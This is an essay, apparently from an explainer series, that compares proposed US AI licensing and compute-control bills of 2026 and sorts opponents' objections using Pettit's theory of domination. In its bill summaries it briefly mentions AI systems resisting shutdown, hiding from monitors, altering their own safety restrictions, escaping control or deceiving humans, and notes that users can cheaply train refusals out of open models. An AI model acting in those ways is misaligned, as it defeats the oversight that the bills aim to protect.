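# Do opponents of AI licensing and compute governance object to power as such, or to predicted harms?

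## What licensing and compute controls would require, and who has proposed them

AI licensing requires developers to get government permission before training, releasing or running certain AI models. Compute governance controls AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Legislators, officials and some AI companies have proposed both since 2023, mostly in the United States, and both have met opposition from open-source developers, civil-liberties groups, technologists and campaigners for a "right to compute". Some opponents predict bad effects, such as slower research or weaker security. Others hold that nobody should have such power over a general-purpose technology, even if they used it well. Lawmakers might satisfy critics who fear bad effects by drafting a better law, but that would not satisfy those who reject the power itself.

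Much of what opponents object to exists only in vetoed or pending bills. These bills differ widely, and some of the best known would not require anyone to get permission.

### Weights, and why a release is final

A large language model is a fairly short program plus an enormous set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns input into output. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result is a file. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one cheap disk.

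In a closed release, the company keeps the model's weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface. It can log requests, refuse some of them, ban users, fix faults quickly or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, though its training data and code may stay private, so it is not necessarily open source. Soon after publication, people unknown to the developer have copies on their own machines. The developer can delete the original or issue a better version, but the copies remain unchanged, and users who dislike the model's refusals can cheaply train them away. A control on open weights therefore has to apply before publication, because afterwards the law can punish people for what they do with the model but cannot recall the copies.

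### Four kinds of control

Licensing in the strict sense means requiring permission to train or release an AI system. The clearest example is the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8195*, the "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act" of the 2023–24 session, which never left committee. A 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have much the same effect through testing. Under its text, nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting the requirements of a federal evaluation programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of "advanced", but according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

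Limits on publishing model weights are usually part of a broader rule on releasing models. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's deployment in an emergency. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers open-weight releases. The order would also apply to versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working independently would apparently remain free to use them.

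Reporting above a computing threshold asks less of a developer. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a company had to tell the Commerce Department when it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication, and had to share the results of its safety tests. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

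6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹ weights) × (1.56 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the model fell outside the rule. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 25,000 of the Nvidia chips then in use 10 million seconds, or just under four months, if each did perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can work out in advance whether it applies. However, the computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do, and it becomes a worse one as engineers learn to get more from each operation.

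Controls on chips and data centres apply at an earlier stage. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Domestically, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would halt construction and upgrading of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passed laws requiring federal review and approval of AI products before release. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 of the chips in the example above, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in seven months. The moratorium is mainly a means of getting Congress to pass licensing laws.

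### From Altman's testimony to the companies' own blueprints

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put licensing on the American agenda in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away. The executive order issued that October required reporting but not licensing, and started a public consultation on open weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

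California came closer to a binding law with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut down any copy they controlled. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers for violations, but no official would have approved releases in advance. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

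By June 2026, the month of a White House executive order on voluntary pre-release checks and of export controls on AI models, AI companies were publishing their own proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for mandatory testing but disagreed over whether the government should be able to block a release. According to Khan's close reading of OpenAI's blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would require federal testing before release but give the tester no power to block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, was modeled on aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed.

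### Three bills of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is a stand-alone piece of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Developers would not need permission to train or release a model. Anyone who trains one with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it by the day of release. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years, would also have to publish a risk framework, pay for a yearly audit and file a disclosure statement, without which it could not lawfully develop or run a frontier model.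 This filing requirement resembles a licence, but the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground to reject one because the model is dangerous. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an outside assessor, who would need a government licence.

The assessors would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model, but only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime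 with no meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

A developer has a long route of appeal. The Secretary may first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without either if there is no time. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary bears the burden of proof but also conducts the hearing or chooses the officer who does. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a fresh finding. Constitutional challenges aside, the developer can go to court only after a final order, so no judge reviews a provisional order that lapses without one. The federal district court in Washington may set a final order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful,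 and the developer can then go to the appeals court. The bill balances this by barring all officials, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917. The bill would not require companies to get permission for their AI systems. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training would cost over $100 million in computing, and that offer those systems through a hosted service or similar channel. These companies would have to keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to use these means after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National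 Intelligence.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the bill's targets as systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident had already occurred, and only one of the four qualifying kinds of incident involves a minimum amount of damage (ten deaths or $100 million). The other three are interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor and a "loss-of-control scenario", which is broad enough to include a system altering its own safety restrictions without authorization. A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the petition would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also ask the federal appeals court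 in Washington for review within 60 days. A firm that only posted weights for download would seem to fall outside the present definition, but Homeland Security would revise that definition every year and would have to consider how companies make their weights available.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas propose a licence. Their Ban Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Some systems could never get approval. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance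 across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is so loose that the department would have to decide whether the best current models already meet it. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

The department's secretary would have far more discretion than any official under the other two bills. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the secretary would decide what counts as "advanced", using a threshold that could change with the technology, and would have complete access to the laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison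 for up to 20 years. The sponsors' summary describes no appeal against a refusal, though general administrative law would ordinarily allow a developer to sue.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them appears to be the FRONTIER Act, since it included transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The November elections improved those odds, although Wilkins was unsure whether moderate Democrats would come to support the ban. All three bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

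### The case for control

Proponents start from a few capabilities, above all help with biological and chemical weapons and with large cyberattacks, that could let a small number of people do harm on a scale once possible only for states. The findings of a 2024 U.S. Senate bill attribute warnings of this kind to the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. Most law deters by punishing people afterwards, which assumes that the police can find the culprit and that society can absorb the first offence, and neither is safe to assume here. An official who wrongly holds back a harmless model deprives the public of some months of its benefits and can reverse the decision, but a developer who wrongly publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot take them back, and anyone who kept a copy can use whatever is later discovered about what it can do. Developers are badly placed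 to make that judgement alone, because they are racing each other and strangers would bear most of the loss. Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that voluntary commitments, which rest on a company's own tolerance for risk, are not how any other industry works. On this view, somebody outside the company must be able to refuse a release in advance, because refusing afterwards would do no good.

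## How to tell an objection to power as such from a forecast of harm

An official who can block a release in advance has power over developers who have done nothing wrong and may never do so. Some opponents expect the official to misuse that power, while others would object even if they trusted the official completely. Both groups talk about "power" and "control", so readers can't tell them apart by those words. Philosophers have long debated whether it makes sense to object to a power that nobody will misuse, often in response to Philip Pettit.

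### The kindly master

Pettit set out his account in *Republicanism* (1997), *On the People's Terms* (2012) and *Just Freedom* (2014). It is called "republican" after the Roman republic, not the American party. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes can travel, speak his mind and choose his own work. He seems to have nearly all of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) calls "negative" liberty, the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. The Romans still thought him unfree, and Pettit agrees, because he can do these things only as long as his master lets him. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002) quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, who held that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is as much a slave as one who serves the worst.

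Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination in terms of interference. You interfere with my choice if you remove one of my options, attach a penalty to it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. You dominate me if you have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if you never use it. Pettit calls such power arbitrary, meaning only that it is unchecked, regardless of how wise the decisions are.

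One of Pettit's examples is closer to regulation than slavery is. An employer could fire workers for speaking out about the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers speak freely, but only with the employer's permission. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit also describes a doorkeeper who leaves every door in front of you open but could shut any of them at his own discretion. An unchecked power to suspend AI models would put its holder in the doorkeeper's position, because even if all developers were publishing without hindrance, they would be doing so only with the holder's permission.

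The master cannot answer this complaint by behaving better, because he would be less likely to interfere but still able to. Pettit accepts that the more likely interference is, the more reason there is to worry. But he thinks being under someone's power is a separate reason, which stays the same however unlikely interference becomes. The complaint also does not depend on the slave feeling unfree. Someone who learns only afterwards that another person had such power over him was still unfree at the time.

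Pettit's view still leaves room for regulation. He thinks it is better to live under a fair law that interferes with you than under a kindly master who does not. According to Pettit, the historian Quentin Skinner considers the two equally bad. Pettit also sees law as people's main protection against domination by employers, spouses and corporations. A republican could therefore support AI licensing as a check on companies that would otherwise decide alone what risks to impose on everyone else.

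Pettit argues that domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects the "basic liberties", the choices that matter for living well in a given society, so not every unchecked power is a serious wrong on his account. His examples include communicating with others, managing one's own affairs and having access to material resources. People need enough security in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A republican opponent of compute controls would therefore have to show that training a model, or publishing its weights, is a basic liberty. That is easier to argue for a person running a small model at home than for a company spending $140 million on a training run.

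### Two questions

Pettit's account suggests sorting objections by whether they would stand even if the people making them were sure that the control would be used well and do no harm. An objection that would still stand is outcome-independent. Any other is a forecast, either of bad effects such as slower research or weaker security (a predicted-harm objection) or of misuse by whoever holds the control (a predicted-abuse objection).

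"Harm" here has to mean the effects of a control other than being subject to it. Pettit thinks domination is bad in itself, and if that counted as a harm, nobody could grant that a control does no harm and still object to it. "Used well" means that officials stop only the models that the control exists to stop. Even when used well, a licence requirement interferes with every developer, because they all have to apply, whereas an emergency power may never interfere with anyone.

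If an objection doesn't depend on outcomes, the next step is to ask whether it would still apply if public rules constrained the control and the people subject to it could appeal. If not, it is an objection to arbitrary power; otherwise, it is a rights claim. Someone making a rights claim thinks the control wrongs people by interfering with them at all, however fair the procedure.

Pettit's own standard requires more than rules and a way to appeal. In *Republicanism*, he counted interference as non-arbitrary only if it tracks the interests that people themselves judge they share, as a *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) explains. In *On the People's Terms*, he argues that a state can coerce people without dominating them if those people have an equal share in controlling those in power. In the 2026 paper, this requires stable laws in general terms, independent courts, elections,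 and freedom to contest decisions in court, in the media and in the streets. People who lose should have good reason to think that the decision was "tough luck" and that the system would have reached it without any ill will towards them. Other republicans, including Frank Lovett, require only that impartial rules constrain the power from outside.

The question about rules and appeals uses the lower standard because anyone can check whether a bill provides them. But "public rules" has to mean rules that the people subject to them can contest. Otherwise a complaint that officials wrote the rules in private would count as a rights claim, when it is plainly about arbitrary power.

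The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and court review bind officials far more tightly than anything in the sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill. An opponent of arbitrary power should therefore find the Sanders–Casar bill much worse, whatever they expect of the officials involved. Someone who believes that publishing software should need nobody's permission would care more that one bill requires permission and the other mostly does not, and a better appeals process would not change their mind.

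### Five invented sentences

The sentences below are invented. Nobody quoted in the debate wrote them.

| Invented sentence | Does it stand if good use and no harm are certain? | Does it stand under public rules with an appeal? | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Licensing will slow medical research and drive start-ups abroad." | No | Does not arise | Predicted harm |
| "The Secretary should not be able to pull a model at will, even if no Secretary ever does." | Yes | No | Arbitrary power |
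| "What I run on my own computer is my business, and no statute or court can change that." | Yes | Yes | Rights claim |
| "Power corrupts." | Probably not | Does not arise | Predicted abuse, unless the writer adds more |
| "Licences would slow research, the agency would end up serving big companies, and nobody should need permission to publish code." | The first two reasons do not; the last does | The last probably does | Predicted harm, predicted abuse and a rights claim |

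"Power corrupts" is a generalisation about what happens to people who hold power, although it sounds like an objection to power as such. If a writer who uses the phrase would have no complaint about an office-holder whom power could not corrupt, the objection is a forecast of harm. Many would reply that no such person exists, but that only makes the forecast more confident, since it is still about how office-holders behave. Some writers do use the phrase as shorthand for Pettit's point, and they usually add that even a saint should not have the job. Without such an addition, it is safer to read the phrase as a prediction of abuse.

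The remedy a writer asks for doesn't reliably show which objection they hold. Courts and published rules make abuse less likely and power less arbitrary, so a writer might demand judicial review because they expect abuse or because they object to arbitrary power.

People trying to win an argument typically give every reason they have, as in the last sentence in the table. Because one text can contain several reasons, it makes sense to sort the reasons rather than the texts, including in the real consultation comments discussed later. The order of the reasons shows little about which one the writer would give up last, but the connecting words can show more. Someone who writes that nobody should need permission *because* agencies always end up serving big companies is basing a principle on a forecast, and may drop the principle if they stop believing the forecast.

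### Whether unused power matters only because someone may use it

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative liberty, doubt that Pettit's complaint amounts to more than a forecast. They deny that their own view overlooks the case of the kindly master. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) set out the argument in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*. A negative theory of freedom counts possible as well as actual interference, because a person's freedom depends on which actions he could perform in combination. A slave who keeps his master's favour by flattery could defy him instead, but he could not then go on enjoying the same opportunities, so he has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free person has. The theory weights each possible interference by the probability that it would happen if the person tried to act.

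Invented numbers show how much this can capture. Say that a licensing office refuses 1 percent of releases, and that each decision is independent of the others. A developer with one model to release has a 99 percent chance of getting it out. For a developer who plans 100 releases over the years, the chance of getting all of them out is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A power can take away a good deal of freedom over time even if its holder rarely uses it, and we can see this without a separate idea of domination.

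Republicans call a slave unfree even if his master will almost certainly never interfere. Carter and Kramer's side replies that such masters hardly exist, and that a slave who had one would have no cause for the constant fear that makes slavery seem so bad. Kramer adds that anyone who wants less oppression should usually try to stop people from accumulating oppressive powers. On this view, a person can oppose the creation of a licensing office solely because they predict harm. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, allows two explanations for why the rival theories so often agree about who is free. Domination and probable interference may be the same thing, or they may be different things that tend to occur together. One way to distinguish them is to ask people to imagine a power that will certainly be used well.

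Carter and Shnayderman also object that if even a remote possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, as they take Pettit's view to imply, then nobody has ever been free. There is always some chance that a group will seize the state and gain absolute power over everyone in it.

Pettit answers this by separating two kinds of possibility. Interfering with you may be possible *for* an existing agent, who already has the means and knows it, or it may be possible *that* an agent with such means will one day appear. Only an agent who already has the power dominates you. As Carter and Kramer say, a future coup is worth worrying about in proportion to its probability.

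The same distinction helps sort objections to compute governance. If a statute already authorises an official to suspend models, the official has that power now, and an objection to it can be an objection to power as such. Someone who fears that a register of large chip purchases will one day help a worse government seize the chips is worried about a power that nobody yet has. That objection is a forecast, however strongly the person dislikes concentrated power.

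This seems a good answer to the argument about coups, but it works less well for the case of a master who is almost certain never to interfere. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their account, the slave's exposure to interference depends on how likely it happens to be, and that Pettit does not accept this as an explanation of unfreedom. Pettit thinks the power is objectionable however unlikely interference is, while Carter and Kramer see nothing left to object to as the probability approaches zero. Neither side has an argument that should persuade someone who does not already share its intuition. We can sort objections without settling this dispute. If Carter and Kramer are right, people who object to a power they are sure will be used well are mistaken, but they still hold a different view from people who expect abuse, and different evidence would change their minds.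 It is harder to tell whether people who are told to imagine that a power will certainly be used well can do so, or whether they still expect abuse. Experiments on moral principles, discussed later, bear on this.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong with the kindly master but thinks Pettit has misdescribed it. According to Pettit's summary, Kolodny thinks the main wrong is being placed below another person in a hierarchy. An unequal relation is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when brief, limited or easy to leave. Relations with the state are none of these, so officials need other restraints. They should act only for impersonal reasons, be subject to their own decisions and answer to the public, whose members should have an equal chance to influence them.

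Kolodny also argues that republican freedom is impossible. The people around you could always combine against you, so on Kolodny's reading of Pettit they already dominate you, and giving citizens the means to control the state makes this worse. Simpson had argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that strangers who might combine are not yet an agent with power over you, and that voters and litigants can act together only through the procedures they have. Drivers who all follow the rules of the road can jointly prevent collisions, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Icardi offers republicans another defence, taken from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, that the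 ability to interfere with someone is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power.

Kolodny's view makes the sorting somewhat harder, because the complaint about inferiority depends partly on how the stronger party behaves. Pettit gives the example of Nora and Torvald, the wife and husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were the whole problem, it would be solved if Torvald had entirely good will and perhaps even regretted his legal power over his wife. But Nora would still be under that power. An opponent of licensing who resents officials for treating programmers as children might likewise drop the complaint once sure that the officials would behave decently. Anyone applying the question about good use would then class the complaint as predicted abuse, although the writer never predicted any. Complaints about rank and respect therefore need closer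 examination before being classed as forecasts.

### An objection can be outweighed and still stand

An objection to power as such need not be absolute. Pettit writes that the domination of a choice may always be "pro tanto" bad, meaning that it counts against an arrangement but doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Someone can hold that nobody should have the power to block software, even a person who would use it perfectly, and still accept that power if it were the only way to prevent an engineered pandemic. They still object to the power but think preventing the pandemic matters more, so they will probably want the power to be as narrow as possible and to expire soon.

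The test is whether the objection would still count against the control if the control were used well. Testing whether the person would still oppose the control all things considered would identify only absolutists as objecting to power as such, and would classify everyone else as forecasting harm.

How firmly people hold an objection does not show which kind it is. Someone who predicts harm may be impossible to persuade, for example if they think every licensing scheme must fail in every industry. A believer in non-domination may come to support a control they once opposed when new evidence shows that a class of models is more dangerous than it seemed. This would not show that the principle was a pretext, since they may give it as much weight as before but now weigh it against a greater danger. Evidence that officials would use the control well should reassure anyone who objected because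 they predicted abuse, but it should not change the view of someone who objects to the power itself at all.

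## Open-source advocates: control over one's own tools, and the practical case

The open-source argument predates the dispute over AI and began as a complaint about companies. Richard Stallman, a programmer, started the free software movement in 1983 on the principle that people should control the programs they run. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he lists four freedoms that this control requires: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on exact copies, and to pass on modified ones. If users lack any of these freedoms, the developer decides what the program does on their machines, which Stallman calls "power that no one should have".

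He also thinks developers abuse it. As of April 2023, the movement's directory listed around 600 malicious functions in proprietary programs. But he separates the complaint that proprietary software is "unjust in itself" from the complaint that it tempts its developer to mistreat people. The first complaint, like the one against the kindly master, does not depend on outcomes.

Fair rules would not satisfy Stallman either. A company that published reasonable terms and let customers contest them would still be withholding the four freedoms, so his objection is a rights claim. *Freedom or Power?*, which he wrote with Kuhn, does sound like Pettit when it objects to businesses imposing "arbitrary rules" on users.

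The Free Software Foundation, the movement's main organisation, addressed a real case of this kind in 2026. Some developers publish models under "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid listed uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. The terms are public and aim only at harmful uses. According to the summary in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), the foundation still called the licences unethical because they deny users their freedom. It also presented opposition to them as a way to reduce social injustice, so even this statement includes a claim about effects.

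Stallman's principle is an awkward defence of open-weight models, because most of them do not meet it. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the foundation thinks users also need the complete training inputs, the training settings and the source code. In slides for the FOSDEM software conference, Kooyman adds that training data should be free so that people can retrain a model from scratch. Stallman also thinks that nobody has a duty to publish, and that a developer who keeps a program for private use wrongs nobody. He objects when other people do their computing on the developer's server, which he considers as unjust as giving them a proprietary program. A law that banned publishing weights but let companies sell access would push everyone onto such servers.

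Kuhn and Stallman's definitions create a further difficulty. They call a decision "freedom" if it mainly affects the person who makes it, and "power" if it affects others more. By that test, running a modified model at home is freedom, but publishing the weights of a model that could help strangers build a weapon looks more like power. They could reply that the publisher gives nobody orders and that whoever misuses the model is to blame, but their definition depends on a decision's effects and makes no exception for harm that someone else carries out.

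### How "open source" dropped the moral claim

In January 1998 Netscape announced it would publish the source code of its web browser, and some programmers saw a chance to win over business. They met on 3 February and came up with the term "open source". Raymond (1999), in *The Revenge of the Hackers*, describes what followed as a marketing campaign. Its leaders thought "free software" sounded like communism to managers, and told them stories of "higher reliability and lower cost and better features".

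In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman distinguishes the two views with a test similar to the question about good use. His example is a proprietary program that is powerful and reliable. A pure open-source enthusiast will be surprised that it works so well and ask for a copy. A free-software activist will turn it down, put up with something less convenient and support a free replacement.

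In Raymond's account, the campaigners chose practical arguments because executives would listen to them, and some regarded "open source" as a way of marketing free software. People who give policymakers only practical reasons may also hold a principle that they thought would not persuade, so sorting arguments by kind can be misleading.

### Two statements from 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, applied the argument to AI licensing in July 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to deploy or develop them. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that about a computer or a pen. He concludes that regulators who insist on a guarantee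 have to deny the public access to the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service.

The companies running the service would still have the full model. Howard expects that if AI became extremely powerful, these companies could become more powerful than any state. Others who wanted to compete would try to train their own model, for about $100 million, or obtain the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft. Ordinary people could do neither, and Howard thinks history shows that such large differences in power end in violence or subservience.

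Howard writes about power throughout, but nearly all of what he says about it is prediction. If AI stops short of superintelligence, he thinks licensing would at worst be unnecessary and might let the industry capture its regulator, and "we can live with it". What alarms him is a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. This doesn't quite prove that he has no objection to the power itself, since on Pettit's account unchecked power is a less serious wrong when it affects less important choices, but Howard never makes that argument.

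Howard comes closest to objecting to power as such when he calls the licensing board undemocratic and potentially the most powerful group in the world. The complaint that it is undemocratic would be fair even if its members chose well, and elections or public accountability might answer it, so on its own it is an objection to arbitrary power. But Howard uses it to explain why he expects regulatory capture, which makes it part of a prediction of abuse. His appeal to the Enlightenment also rests on results. He rejects the old view that people are too wicked to be free, arguing that giving everyone education and the vote turned out well.

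Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. He was still worried about unequal access in June 2026. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that if the lab with the best model wants AI to slow down, it should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Since this would restrict the leading lab considerably, Howard's main concern seems to be who gains an advantage from a restriction.

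Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the much shorter *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in autumn 2023, when President Biden issued his executive order on AI and the British government held its AI Safety Summit. The statement's 1,821 signatories include the journalist Maria Ressa, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta. They accept that people can abuse open models, but say the same of proprietary ones, and they argue that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

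The signatories mention concentrated power once, when they predict that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could produce it "in ways that hurt competition and innovation". Their objection there is to its effect on markets. They also want to help regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems, which people who object to official oversight as such would be unlikely to offer. They acknowledge that their views on releasing open models differ, so the statement contains only what they could agree on, and some of them may have had stronger reasons.

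### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, published an open letter with 24 other organisations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), many of the most popular open models come from Chinese companies, and the letter followed a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models.

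Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) traces its case to "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who doubted that software needed tight company control to advance. The term "open source" did not exist until 1998, and the movement that Stallman led in the 1980s wanted freedom for users whether or not it made software better.

The letter's signatories first argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying the leading companies' prices for every task. They then argue that when many organisations can adapt a model, rivalry among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers lowers costs and stops the gains, mostly money, from ending up in a few hands. If an official were certain to block only a few dangerous models, without raising prices or reducing choice, neither argument would be a reason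 to deny the official that power.

Customer control is harder to classify. Organisations want to keep their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid being locked into one provider. A business that relies on a closed model can use it only while the supplier keeps selling it, on terms the supplier can change. The business is dependent even if the supplier behaves perfectly, a complaint similar to Stallman's. But the signatories mostly treat customer control as a question of investment. They say companies want to own the value they create with AI, and that this would add to American prosperity.

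The power in question also belongs to the supplier, while the signatories are arguing against a government control. To connect the two, they have to predict that restrictions would leave customers dependent on closed models. An objection to a company's power as such can therefore be a predicted-harm objection to licensing, because licensing might lead to domination by a company. Howard's argument has the same structure. The prediction is nearly certain to hold for a ban on publishing weights, but it is much weaker for the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which officials might never use against an open model.

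On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them on release. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an empirical question. The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks, because users can protect themselves from a security hole by installing the maintainer's fix, but if the fault is that a model will help with an attack, the attacker can keep using the old copy.

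The signatories' requests are more telling than their admission of risk. They want policymakers to avoid "premature" restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Both phrases allow for restrictions once someone has demonstrated the harm.

Their remaining argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, parts whose breakdown stops the whole system. Closed models can suffer breaches, or go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This is again a prediction. The signatories add that such reliance leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", which might trouble even someone who trusted those providers completely, but they don't develop the thought. They never suggest that officials would abuse a power to restrict models, or that officials should not have one.

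Lawmakers can meet objections like these by redrafting, as they did in California. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 state law that required operating-system providers to collect a user's age or birth date during account setup. The volunteers who maintain versions of Linux may have no user accounts, and open-source groups complained. Legislators then revised the rules to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater thinks open projects should still face some regulation, but that a developer's duties should match what the developer knows and can control.

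Most of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and would depend less on a handful of large customers if thousands of organisations ran models themselves. Dell sells servers, and Microsoft and IBM sell cloud computing. Meta and Mistral have published weights. Perplexity and Replit build products on models, so they benefit when models are cheap, as do Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups. More than 250 organisations eventually signed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the cloud companies Amazon and CoreWeave, and Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models. It does not list Anthropic. These interests help to explain who signed, but they do not make the arguments wrong, and Mozilla and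 the Linux Foundation also signed.

### The dissident's laptop

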